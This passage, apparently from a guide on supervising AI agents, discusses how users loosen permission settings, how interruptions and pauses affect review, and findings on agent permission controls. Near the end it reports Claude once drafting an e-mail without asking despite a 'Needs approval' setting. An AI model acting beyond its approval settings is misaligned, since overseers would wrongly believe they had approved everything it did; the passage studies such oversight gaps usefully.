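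Users already widen permissions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be true, but the figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections.

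Many users give agents far more permission than they need to. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's figures on auto mode, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Frequent permission prompts may have encouraged this, since annoyed users can stop them all at once.

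### Fewer pauses, with more time for each

Unlike most of the techniques in the earlier chapters, friction slows review down, but it can still reduce the total effort in two ways.

One reason to add a pause is to prevent errors from escaping review. Before she opens the heat-pump report, the director could spend five minutes writing down what it would have to show to justify an office in Warsaw. She can't guess the sales figure, but she might write "room for a newcomer" and "buyers can still afford it in two years", and then notice that the report covers neither. Suppose one report in ten has an omission that would waste 40 hours. On average, the five minutes save as much time as they take if they raise her chance of noticing such an omission by about 2 percentage points.

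The other is to replace many weak checks with a few careful ones. Suppose the agent asks for permission 51 times while it prepares the report, 50 times to open a web page and once to e-mail the distributor. At 20 seconds each, the requests take 17 minutes, and by the time the e-mail comes up she has perhaps a 5% chance of stopping it. If the agent asked only about the e-mail, she could spend two minutes on it. Even if she stopped it only half the time, she would save 15 minutes and be ten times as likely to prevent the mistake. This works only if the other 50 actions are safe without her approval, for example because the software lets the agent read web pages but not fill in forms.

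She may not be able to set this up in the product she uses. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Codex, a user who switched on automated review had to use it for every tool in the session. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Claude once created an e-mail draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. A draft does little harm, and skipping that prompt might even make the user more attentive to the next one. But someone who relied on the setting would wrongly believe she had approved everything the agent did.
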